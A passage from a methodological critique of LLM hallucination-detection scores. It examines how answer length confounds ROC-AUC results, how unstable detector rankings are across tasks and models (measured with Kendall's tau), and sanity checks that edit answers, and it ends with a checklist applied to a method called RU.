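For invented names, answer length can help detect fabrication even when every label is right, because refusals tend to be short. A better judge therefore might not lower the token count's average ROC-AUC of 0.70 on nonexistent things. Users might not mind a warning based on length, since it can still be correct. But it would give no reason to prefer CCP to a word counter, and it would fail on a model that writes long refusals or short fabrications.

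One way to test whether a score reflects only length is to compare answers of similar length. Agnimo and colleagues did this for questions about supplied documents, where longer answers contained errors more often. For Llama 2 13B, the share with errors rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, token count scored close to chance. CCP and sequence probability still scored 0.64 to 0.75 in every fifth for Mistral 7B, but fell to around chance or below for both Llama models. So CCP detected something besides length in Mistral's answers, but apparently not in Llama's.

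The cap on answer length ruled out this check on nonexistent things, and MulFactTrap's 100-token limit would probably do the same. Zhang and colleagues could still report the ROC-AUC of the token count for each model, which would take almost no work and give readers a baseline for the other scores.

### How stable rankings are

A score that ranks first in one comparison may not rank first in the next. Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely two rankings of the scores agree. Tau is the number of pairs of scores that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

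When they kept the model fixed and changed the task, the average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13. At 0.10, two rankings agree on 55% of pairs, so knowing which of two scores did better on one task is little more use than a coin toss for predicting the other. When they kept the task fixed and changed the model, agreement was better but uneven:

| Task | Average tau between models | Pairs in the same order |
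|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 0.71 | 86% |
| Short factual questions | 0.66 | 83% |
| Supplied documents | 0.34 | 67% |
| Nonexistent things | 0.30 | 65% |

Of the four tasks, nonexistent things had the ranking of uncertainty scores that changed most between models, even though all three models are of a similar age and two belong to the same family. A ranking from one model is therefore weak evidence about another, especially on trap questions. The bottom of the ranking is steadier than the top. For instance, Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model.

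The rankings of Zhang and colleagues' baselines are just as changeable. Five of the six baselines rank first among the baselines in at least one of the eight columns. On the trap questions, 11 of the 15 pairs of baselines switch order between LLaMA3 and Mistral. Some of these switches involve tiny differences, but they make it hard to pick the best baseline in advance.

No published study seems to have re-evaluated RU. For reasoning tasks, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that small edits to the answers can overturn a ranking of detectors. They tested eight detectors on answers that included the models' written reasoning. In one version, they replaced each final answer with the correct one. In another, they deleted the step that stated the final answer. They kept the rest of the reasoning and the original labels, so a detector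 that judged the reasoning should have scored about the same in both versions.

Many detectors did not perform well when the final answers were replaced or deleted. On puzzles about tracking objects that change hands, with answers from Gemma 3 27B, the detector RACE ranked second of eight with replaced answers (ROC-AUC 0.76) and seventh with deleted ones (0.55). On graduate-level science questions, it scored 0.24 and 0.59. The test puts methods that compare final answers at a disadvantage, since making those answers identical removes what they measure. It also favors the detector that Zollicoffer and colleagues introduce, which ignores the final answer by design. Still, it shows that a good ROC-AUC on unedited answers may depend on one small part of the text.

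Because a biography has no final answer to replace, the nearest equivalent would be to delete stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I have no information", or to cut every answer to its first 20 tokens, and then recompute the scores with the original labels. If a score's lead disappears, the lead probably came from the form of the refusal or the length of the answer.

### A checklist for published results

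These questions apply to any table of ROC-AUC figures for uncertainty scores. The right-hand column answers them for RU.

| Question | RU's published results |
|---|---|
| Does the stated gain follow from the figures? | No. The mean gain over the best baseline is about 0.065, not 0.1 to 0.2. |
| Do all scores use the same answers and the same unit? | Not for RU's fact-level form. The whole-answer figures also imply different mixes of answers for LLaMA3 and Vicuna. |
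| Are the baselines computed correctly? | Predictive entropy isn't, if the code follows the printed formula. |
| Do the baselines get the same information? | No. Only RU uses the three-way labels. |
| Is there a trivial baseline, such as token count or the label alone? | No. |
| Are there error bars or paired tests? | No. Rough estimates support a gain on Vicuna and probably Mistral. |
| Have people checked the labels? | Zhang and colleagues report no check of Yi-Lightning's verdicts on the answers. |
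| Are results for real and invented names separate? | Partly. The trap questions have their own table, but the real names appear only in the mixture. |
| Does the ranking hold across models? | RU leads on both sets for Vicuna and Mistral, and on one set each for LLaMA3 and ChatGLM3. |
| Can others repeat the test? | Probably. The code is public, and all four models have open weights. |
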